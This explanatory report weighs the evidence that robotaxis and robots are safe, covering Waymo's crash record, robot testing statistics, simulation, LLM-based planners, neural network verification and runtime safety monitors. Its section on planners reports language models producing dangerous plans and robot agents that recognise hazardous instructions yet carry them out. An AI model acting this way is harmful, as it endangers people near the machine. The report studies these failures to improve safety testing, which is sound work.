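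Waymo's adjustment is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. Waymo's injury rate there, 0.67 per million miles, is 47% below the IIHS benchmark. This comparison mixes different years and definitions, and it is close to the least favourable one that can be made from the two sources.

Waymo may also undercount serious injuries. It includes a crash only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. A Texas law firm's guide, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), found four Waymo reports labelled as serious with hospitalisation between June 2025 and July 2026 alone. Even tripling Waymo's count would give 9 serious crashes, still far fewer than 58.

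Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Waymo reports 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A second study, of 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the researchers allowed for Waymo's newer cars by comparing them only with recent models. Claims also indicate fault better than crash counts do. Waymo staff co-wrote the studies, which therefore support the IIHS result mainly because they use different data.

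### Deaths

None of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study killed anyone. The human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the rate RAND used, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes and not deaths. At that rate we would expect about 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.1), or about one third. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than the human one.

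Its cars have since driven much further, but they have been in three fatal crashes:

- On 19 January 2025, several vehicles collided in San Francisco, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Early reports did not blame the Waymo.
- On 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was giving way to a pedestrian. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) recounts.
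- On 7 August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to police statements in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*.

Reyes notes that nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. The deaths still belong in the comparison because the human figures also include every vehicle in a fatal crash, regardless of fault.

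The first two fall within the 271 million miles to June 2026. At the human rate in the IIHS study, we would expect about six fatal crashes in that distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. That is encouraging, but it just misses the usual standard of 95% confidence. To meet it with two fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed about 285 million miles. Counting the Dallas crash, it would need about 350 million. The benchmark also includes faster roads than most of those Waymo used. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were half the benchmark, we would expect three fatal crashes, and two would not be unusually few. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a comparison of deaths.

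### Hazards that a crash rate can miss

The Austin school district counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when the buses run. Police in Austin and Atlanta issued citations, though Education Week (2026) reports that some videos also show human drivers passing the buses. Waymo issued a recall over the problem in December 2025, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January.

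Passing a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody, so it doesn't add to the crash count unless a child steps out and is hit. Cars encounter school buses so rarely that a fleet could mishandle every one and still have a very low average crash rate. A fault in shared software can also affect thousands of cars at once, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo said that a fully attentive human would probably have hit the child at about 14. That may be right about the braking, but it assumes the human would also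 have been driving at 17. Other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked cars were nearby, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026), and a careful driver might already have slowed down. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the cause, and NHTSA has opened its own evaluation.

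According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo had issued six recalls by the summer of 2026. Earlier ones dealt with low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, and with towed vehicles. The May recall came after an empty car detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove in anyway. In June the company recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to NHTSA, because the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

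That recall didn't end the problem. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo had begun offering freeway rides only a year earlier. Both the IIHS study and Waymo's own comparison exclude freeways, so hundreds of millions of miles on city streets gave little reason to expect safe driving on freeways.

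### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Outsiders can count the other operators' crashes but can't calculate how many happen per mile. For Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists 50 crashes that people would probably have reported, and for Zoox it lists 10. Zoox's 10 crashes would be a good record over 10 million miles but a bad one over 1 million.

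Raw crash counts mostly reflect which company drives the most. Between June 2025 and July 2026, Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file, by Reyes's count. *AI, take the wheel*, in the Dallas Observer, describes a federal investigation of robotaxis booked through Uber, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 16 crashes is a lot without knowing how many miles the robotaxis drove.

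Some mileage is public. California's permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and the state Assembly's analysis also mentions 927 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in 12 months. Dividing the crashes by the miles would produce an alarming but meaningless rate, because the crash count includes crashes during Waymo's commercial rides and the test mileage excludes those rides.

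Waymo's record doesn't show that another company's robotaxis are safe. Those cars may have different sensors, software, remote staff and rules about when to stay off the road, and any of these could change how often they crash. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless cars they studied, and warn that the results may not hold even for Waymo in new cities. At most, Waymo's record is evidence that a robotaxi can have a low crash rate. That gives a second company reason for some initial optimism, but the company would still have to show that its system is similar in the ways that affect crashes, or drive enough miles to establish its own record.

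### Safer than the average driver, and safe enough

Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe. Waymo agrees that its published comparison isn't meant to determine what level of safety is reasonable. It judges that separately, before releasing new software, and sets out the evidence in a safety case. The crash record is then a check on whether that judgement was sound.

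The best reason to treat "safer than average" as enough is that more people could die while we wait for better cars. A RAND study cited by Waymo modelled this choice and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. The argument is strong if a robotaxi's alternative is an average driver and if the companies keep improving. But it adds up everyone's risks, so it doesn't show that any particular risk is acceptable. A family whose child is hit beside a school bus gains nothing from the drunk-driving crashes that robotaxis prevented elsewhere. A good average doesn't excuse a company for leaving that danger in place if it could have removed it with a software change, or by keeping its cars away from school buses until it had one.

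A regulator can therefore accept the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers and still restrict where they drive. California's order in November applied to freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven few miles and have a known fault, but not to city streets, where their record is strongest.

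## Testing robots in laboratories, scenarios and simulation

Waymo needed years of driving on public roads to build its crash record. The maker of a new robot has no such record and can't responsibly collect one without some reason to think the robot is safe, so it starts with tests. Testers choose what the robot will face, which lets them study a rare danger without waiting for it to occur but also makes the result depend on their choices.

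### How a trial works

A robot's "policy" is the learned part that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. To test a policy, roboticists choose a task, arrange the robot and the objects, let the robot try, score the attempt, and put everything back for the next trial. Small differences in any of these steps can change the result. If a cup starts two centimetres closer to the gripper in one policy's trials than in another's, the first policy may look better than it is.

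In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) took unusual care in comparing policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks with policies trained on only one task. Before each real trial, an evaluator moved the objects until they matched a picture of the required starting scene laid over the live camera image. The evaluator then ran each policy from that scene in random order, without knowing which was which. The team ran 50 real trials for every combination of task, policy and test condition, and usually 200 in simulation.

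The evaluators scored each trial by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of the trials and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the success results and 6.25% in the answers to individual questions. Errors of that size matter little when one policy succeeds far more often than another, but they would invalidate a claim that a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts.

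Overall, the broadly trained policies did better once they had some extra training on the task. One of them learned to set a breakfast table better from 15% of the available demonstrations than a single-task policy did from all of them. The team chose tasks that the robots would fail about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. The success rates help show which training method works better, but they don't predict how often a robot would fail in somebody's kitchen.

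Researchers define success differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands with several fingers. One paper required the hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the papers stated the number of trials. Among those that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was 10.

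### What fifty successes show

By the rule of three, 50 successes in 50 trials leave open a failure rate of up to about 3/50, or 6%, at 95% confidence. The exact limit after *n* straight successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which differs noticeably from 3/*n* only when there are few trials:

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
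| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 5.8%, at which a hospital robot making 200 deliveries a day would fail about 12 times a day.

Fifty successes with the same cup are mainly evidence about that cup. Abuelsamen calculates that researchers need to test a robot on about 93 different objects to estimate its success rate with unfamiliar objects to within ten percentage points, however many times they test each one. Of the 40 papers in the review that reported how many new objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

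### Telling which of two policies is better

Comparisons between policies have the same problem. Suppose two policies each succeed 70% of the time, and researchers give each one 20 trials. Their observed success rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points, or four successes, in more than a fifth of such comparisons.

If researchers respond to an unclear result by running a few more trials and repeating an ordinary statistical test, they are more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist, because each check is another chance for luck to look like a real difference. When there is no real difference, researchers who apply a test with a 5% error rate after each of five equal batches of trials, and stop at the first positive result, will wrongly find one about 14% of the time.

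Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test that lets researchers check results repeatedly during an experiment. Researchers set a maximum number of trials in advance, and the test spreads the permitted 5% risk of error over all of them. After each pair of trials, they use the test to decide whether to declare a winner or continue. If they reach the maximum without a winner, the result is inconclusive.

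Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of trials, and their test needed only about 20 trials of each to tell which was better. But 100 trials each were not enough to tell whether Octo or OpenVLA, two well-known policies, was better at putting a carrot on a plate, which they did in 68% and 76% of trials respectively. If those were the true success rates, the researchers would have had to allow for about 500 trials each. A robot maker that changes its software and sees success rise from 68% to 76% over 50 trials therefore has little reason to think the change helped.

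More informative scores can reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen describes a later method from Snyder and colleagues that gives partial credit for progress. In one case, the method needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 if trials were scored only as success or failure.

One laboratory can also test only a few rooms and tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread its tests over seven universities with the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own scenes and instructions. A central server sent them two randomly chosen policies without naming them, and they ran both from the same starting scene and recorded which they preferred. The researchers ranked seven policies from 612 such comparisons. To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, which made 4,284 trials in all. The ranking from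 paired comparisons agreed with these full results better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did.

That is good evidence that testing on a narrow set of tasks can misrank general-purpose robots. The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, since the full results came from its own scenes. A ranking also doesn't show that the top policy is safe or good enough to use. Evaluators sometimes gave two policies equal marks for progress but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently, and a patient in a corridor would not always want a robot to move that way.

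### Completing a task safely

A robot can finish a delivery after shoving a patient aside. If testers count only completed tasks, this scores as well as a careful delivery. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore proposes the safe-success rate:

safe-success rate = trials completed with no unacceptable violation / all trials

Each trial then has one of four outcomes. Suppose that testers give two delivery robots 100 trials each:

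| Outcome | Example | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | Delivers the sample without incident | 68 | 68 |
| Unsafe success | Delivers it after shoving a patient aside | 12 | 0 |
| Safe failure | Stops and calls a nurse | 15 | 32 |
| Unsafe failure | Hits a trolley and drops the sample | 5 | 0 |

Robot A completes 80 of its 100 tasks, 12 of them unsafely, so its completion rate is 80% but its safe-success rate is 68%. Robot B completes only 68 of its 100 tasks, all safely, so it looks worse on a conventional test even though its safe-success rate is the same. Robot A behaves unsafely 17 times in total, while robot B never does. The hospital needs all four numbers to see this difference. Even so, 100 trials without an unsafe outcome don't rule out an unsafe-outcome rate of up to 3%.

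Safe failures can be justified or needless. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tests, a policy that had to turn a cup upside down never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. It broke nothing, but a robot that often fails to move is of little use. A robot that stops because a child is in the way also fails to deliver on time, but it is right to stop. Testers should record why a robot stopped, so that its makers don't remove justified stops while trying to fix needless ones.

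They also have to decide before the trials what counts as an unacceptable violation, for example any contact above a certain force. Otherwise the supplier can watch the video afterwards and reclassify a shove as acceptable. Even with a fixed limit, the violation rate counts a bruise and a broken hip equally, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends also reporting severity and the worst outcome.

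### Choosing scenarios

Ordinary trials may never include the situations that worry the hospital most. In scenario-based testing, engineers specify and stage these situations. In one scenario, a visitor might step out of a doorway 1.5 metres ahead of the delivery robot while it carries a full load over a wet floor. In another, engineers might disable a sensor or delay the camera images during a trip to test whether the robot detects the fault and responds safely.

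Engineers can find scenarios in accident reports, their own hazard analysis, and the limits of the operational design domain. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household robots, draws its 91 hazardous scenes from housing and product safety standards and from surveys by home insurers. Such sources cover things that already hurt people at home, but they may miss dangers that only a robot would create.

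A large number of scenarios doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose the hospital cares about four postures a person might be in, and three levels each of lighting, floor condition, load and robot speed, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. A supplier could run 10,000 trials with an upright adult on a dry, brightly lit floor and cover at most nine of those combinations. Yet 16 well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pair of values, such as "person on the floor" with "dim light". Those 16 could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, or one that depends on something nobody listed, such as a person wearing a costume.

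Computers can also search for failures in simulation. A search program might run a scenario, measure how close the robot came to a person, and change the scenario slightly to bring them closer next time. If it finds 40 collisions in 1,000 attempts, engineers can't conclude that the robot hits people on 4% of its trips, because the program changed the scenarios to make collisions more likely. If all 40 collisions involve a child hidden behind a trolley in dim light, the engineers have found one problem, not 40. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore advises grouping such cases by cause.

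To estimate how often the robot will hit a child in this way, the hospital also needs to know how often the situation arises. If it arises on 10 of every 100,000 trips, and the robot hits the child in 30% of those cases, the hospital should expect three collisions per 100,000 trips. The search is far better at finding the problem than a test of 1,000 randomly chosen trips, which would have about a 90% chance of never including the situation. But the hospital can't learn from the search how often the situation arises, and has to observe real wards to find out.

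Researchers on self-driving cars simulate rare situations more often than they occur and then give them less weight in the average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that the result may be biased because the real mix of situations is difficult to model. An error in a weight makes the average wrong too. For example, if hidden children are five times as common as the hospital thought, collisions with them will be five times as common as it estimated.

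### When a simulated result counts as evidence

Simulation lets engineers stage thousands of collisions without hurting anyone. The results are useful only if the simulated robot succeeds and fails for the same reasons as the real one. Abuelsamen reports a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation but 47 of 50 on a real arm. Simulation can also make a robot look better than it is. One grasping simulation let solid surfaces overlap, so objects could become entangled in the hand and make a bad grasp look secure.

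A simulated hospital corridor can look realistic but have the wrong friction, which will make the robot's simulated stopping distances wrong too. Engineers can check those distances by braking the real robot on a wet floor. It is harder to check whether simulated visitors behave like real people. If they always step aside, the robot will have an excellent record in simulation, but nobody will learn what it does when a confused patient stands still.

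Comparing simulation with reality can also uncover mistakes in the test itself. The Toyota team expected its robots to do better in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but two tasks went better in the real world. In one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator ended each attempt at a fixed time, while the human evaluators had let slow attempts finish. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, their success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's. The team has not yet explained the difference in the other task.

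Badithela and colleagues use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a matching simulation. The average difference between the two shows how far the simulator is off, and they add it to the average of the other simulated trials:

corrected estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

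Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 46 times in simulation (92%) and 40 times in reality (80%). Subtracting this 12-point difference from the original 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 78%.

This method works even if the simulator is badly biased, provided that testers choose the paired trials at random from the situations they care about. In experiments with a real arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, it reduced the number of real trials needed by a modest 20 to 25%. In a case where the simulated and real results were unrelated, it saved no trials. Adding more simulated trials, up to 50,000 alongside 60 real ones, eventually stopped helping because the correction still depended on the 60 real trials.

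The method also estimates an average score, which is a poor measure of the risk of rare injuries. If none of the 60 paired trials includes a collision, researchers can't use them to check whether the simulator reproduces collisions accurately.

### Learned world models

Building a physics simulation of every ward or kitchen takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a learned world model instead. This is a neural network, trained on many videos of robots, that predicts what the camera will see after each movement. Researchers give it a starting picture and the robot's commands, and a person or another AI model judges from the predicted video whether the task succeeded.

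Some of these models rank policies very well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies over the same 90 sessions. But this model was given each session's sequence of actions, so the result shows that it can predict the outcome of given actions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a policy has to react to images the model generates.

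A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. If three policies really succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and a world model predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1. A developer can use those predictions to pick the best policy, but a hospital that relied on them would expect that policy to fail 10% of the time when it really fails 30% of the time.

The errors do tend to be optimistic. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, although the check used only five real trials per task and policy. A common fault is to show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a model trained to avoid this, which cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Those errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so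 the model's error against real trials could be larger.

World models can also rank robot policies in the wrong order. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models wrongly put Octo ahead of OpenVLA when the researchers ran them on a faster, rougher setting. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), adds that a model that ranks familiar policies correctly may be wrong about a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits the model's mistakes. This seriously limits the use of world models in safety testing, because robots have usually recorded little video of dangerous situations.

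### Whether planners recognise danger

Many newer robots use a language model to turn an instruction into a list of steps, which other software carries out. The steps can be dangerous even if the instruction is harmless. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table and shutting it in a drawer both complete the task, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

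The 12,279 planning tasks draw on household task collections, a database of social norms, and injury records from American emergency departments. The model receives a description that includes facts such as "there is a child near the table", but it is not told which actions are dangerous. A program then checks whether the model's plan reaches the goal and whether any step triggers a hidden danger condition. Because the program follows fixed rules, the same plan always gets the same result.

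The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but 19% of its workable plans were dangerous.

The researchers also measured how often each model avoided danger, regardless of whether its plan would have worked. Among open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 27 percentage points in workable plans but only 4.5 points in avoiding danger. The share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of the two rates, so a model that produces a workable plan 90% of the time and avoids danger 50% of the time would complete about 45% of tasks safely. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

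These percentages don't show how often a household robot would do something dangerous. The researchers picked the 1,044 tasks because other models had done poorly on them, and almost every task contains a trap. The task descriptions were also complete and written in a formal language, whereas a real robot would first have to notice the child. But even on a sample of the easier tasks, two large models outside the main experiment produced safe, workable plans only 60% and 64% of the time.

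The 23 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports a test in which six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, controlled robot arms and received four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. On three of the four instructions, no model refused more than once in 20 trials. This small sample is enough to show a problem, because a model that refuses once in 20 trials has a true refusal rate of at most about 22%, at 95% confidence, and even that would be far too low.

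An AI agent may recognise that an instruction is dangerous and carry it out anyway. In *Look Before You Jump In*, ten of twelve agents identified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky when asked to judge them, but only two of the twelve safely refused in more than 70% of the trials in which they had to act. A supplier's demonstration that its robot can answer questions about kitchen safety is therefore very weak evidence of how the robot will behave in a kitchen.

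Tests of whether a robot refuses dangerous instructions should also include harmless ones, because a robot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A clumsy robot can also do well by accident. If it plans to put a toaster somewhere dangerous but can't pick it up, the testers will record a safe failure. An update that improves the robot's grip can then make it more dangerous, because it may carry out the same plan unless something outside the planner blocks the movement.

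## Mathematical proof and protection during operation

Testers can try only some of the situations a robot will meet, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including those nobody has tried. When engineers can't prove enough about a learned component, they can add simpler parts that block dangerous movements.

### What a proof about a network covers

To verify a neural network formally, engineers define a set of inputs *X* and a requirement on the output. They then try to prove that:

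for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) meets the requirement

Here *f* is the function the trained network computes. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verification programs look for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output breaks the requirement. If a program shows that none exists, the requirement holds for every input in *X*, even if *X* is infinite.

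The simplest method tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the second computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the method gives *z* a range of −4 to 4. In fact *z* equals 2*x*₁, so it always lies between −2 and 2. A requirement that *z* stay below 3 is therefore met, but this method can't confirm it and returns "unknown".

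The error is always on the cautious side, so the method never proves a false claim. Better methods track how the values depend on one another, or split *X* into smaller pieces and check each one. With enough splitting, a program can always determine whether the claim is true for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

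### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a system in development that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. The network then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

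Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification method and applied it to the system's networks. One requirement covered an aircraft approaching from directly ahead, defined as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft. The researchers proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice anywhere in that region.

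A network that meets this requirement always advises a turn. The proof doesn't show that the turn will come in time, or that the aircraft's sensors measured the distance correctly.

The researchers found that one network failed a requirement because its advice disagreed with the original table on at least one input, and the plan was to retrain it. Another requirement failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the requirement had been too strict. They used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they acknowledged that they couldn't fully guarantee their results.

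### What verification programs can handle now

In 2017, Reluplex took nearly three hours per network, on average, to prove one of the aircraft requirements. The leading program in 2026, α,β-CROWN, proves many of the aircraft cases in about two seconds each. The 2026 times come from an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports eleven. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

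Some of the networks were large, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. But most claims about images are narrow. They concern local robustness, which means that changing the pixels of one correctly classified picture by any amount up to a fixed limit will not change the network's answer.

One set of 100 cases covered tiny camera movements indoors, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels in seven millionths of a second. The best programs proved 93 of these cases. For a simplified object detector that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no program proved any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

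The verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require programs to produce their proofs so that others can check them. But the tools are improving quickly. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

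Vision-language-action models are much harder to verify. They often have billions of parameters, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify the memory of graphics processors as the practical limit on verification. They also take instructions in words, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a program that can only query a model may have to try every sequence, unless engineers can describe the permitted ones compactly, for instance with a grammar. A hospital could restrict its robot to commands of the form "take this item to that ward", but it would lose much of the model's flexibility.

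### Why nobody can write down "every image containing a person"

The aircraft networks receive distances and angles, so "an aircraft directly ahead" is easy to express as ranges of those values. A camera image is a list of brightness values, 921,600 of them for a colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels. No set of ranges for those values identifies the pictures with a person in them, because a patch of white pixels could be a nurse's coat, a sheet or the wall.

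Describing a person as something with a head, a torso and legs doesn't help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* points out that engineers would then have to define a leg in terms of pixels, which is just as hard.

Researchers have tried using another model in place of the missing definition. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, studied a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marking. They trained a second network to draw what the camera would see at a given distance and angle to the marking, then joined the two networks so that the input was a pair of physical quantities, as in the aircraft system. They divided the range of positions into 400 cells and used a verification program to check, for each cell, whether every estimate would be within 0.25 metres of the true distance. The images were black and white and only 16 by 16 pixels.

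*CAMUS* (2019) proposes including a simulator in the proof, so that a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws as one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a separately trained network as the definition and suggests that regulators could supply it. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty with an Audi network that picks the next point for a car to steer towards, and also trained an extra component to describe the inputs.

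These proofs are valid, but they show only that two models agree. A proof about an image generator's pictures doesn't cover a child in a costume if the generator never draws one. If a regulator's reference network and a supplier's detector both fail to recognise such a child, they agree, and the verification program will find no fault.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers can still protect people from a network they can't verify. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine and a much simpler one serves as a backup. Engineers prove that the simple controller can keep the machine safe from any state within a certain region. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine can leave that region. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller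 but not the complex one, which can therefore be a neural network of any size. This general approach is called runtime assurance.

Take a faster version of the hospital's delivery robot, which travels at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its simple controller just brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, and there is a delay of 0.3 seconds between a camera image and the brakes engaging. Its stopping distance is:

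*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.45 + 0.56 ≈ 1.0 metre

The robot can therefore recover as long as a person standing ahead is more than about a metre away. If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.15 metres between checks, so the monitor must brake slightly earlier, once the gap falls below 1.16 metres.

The safe region also depends on what engineers assume about people. The robot takes 1.05 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers another 1.05 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to brake at a gap of more than 2 metres. For a robot lifting a patient, braking isn't enough, and engineers would need to prove that a simple controller can lower the patient safely from any position in the region.

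Now suppose a software update brings in a larger person detector, and the delay rises from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. The stopping distance becomes:

1.5 × 0.6 + 0.56 ≈ 1.5 metres

The old proof is still mathematically correct, but its safety guarantee no longer applies because it assumed a delay of 0.3 seconds. The monitor triggers the brakes when the gap is between 1.0 and 1.16 metres, but the robot travels 0.9 metres before they engage and hits the person at 1.1 to 1.3 metres per second.

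*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other faults that can invalidate an assumption, including drifting sensors, outdated position estimates and weak brakes. Engineers can guard against some of them by measuring the assumed quantities while the robot is running. If the robot detects the longer delay and slows to 1.1 metres per second, it can again stop in just under a metre. SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* describes a research programme with this aim. Engineers treat assurance at design time as provisional and keep re-evaluating it as the system and its surroundings change.

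### Control barrier functions

The monitor in a Simplex design either leaves the learned controller alone or takes over completely. With a control barrier function, a filter can instead correct individual commands by as little as necessary. Engineers choose a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is then every state where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

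d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large but only slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it can't fall. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays in that set.

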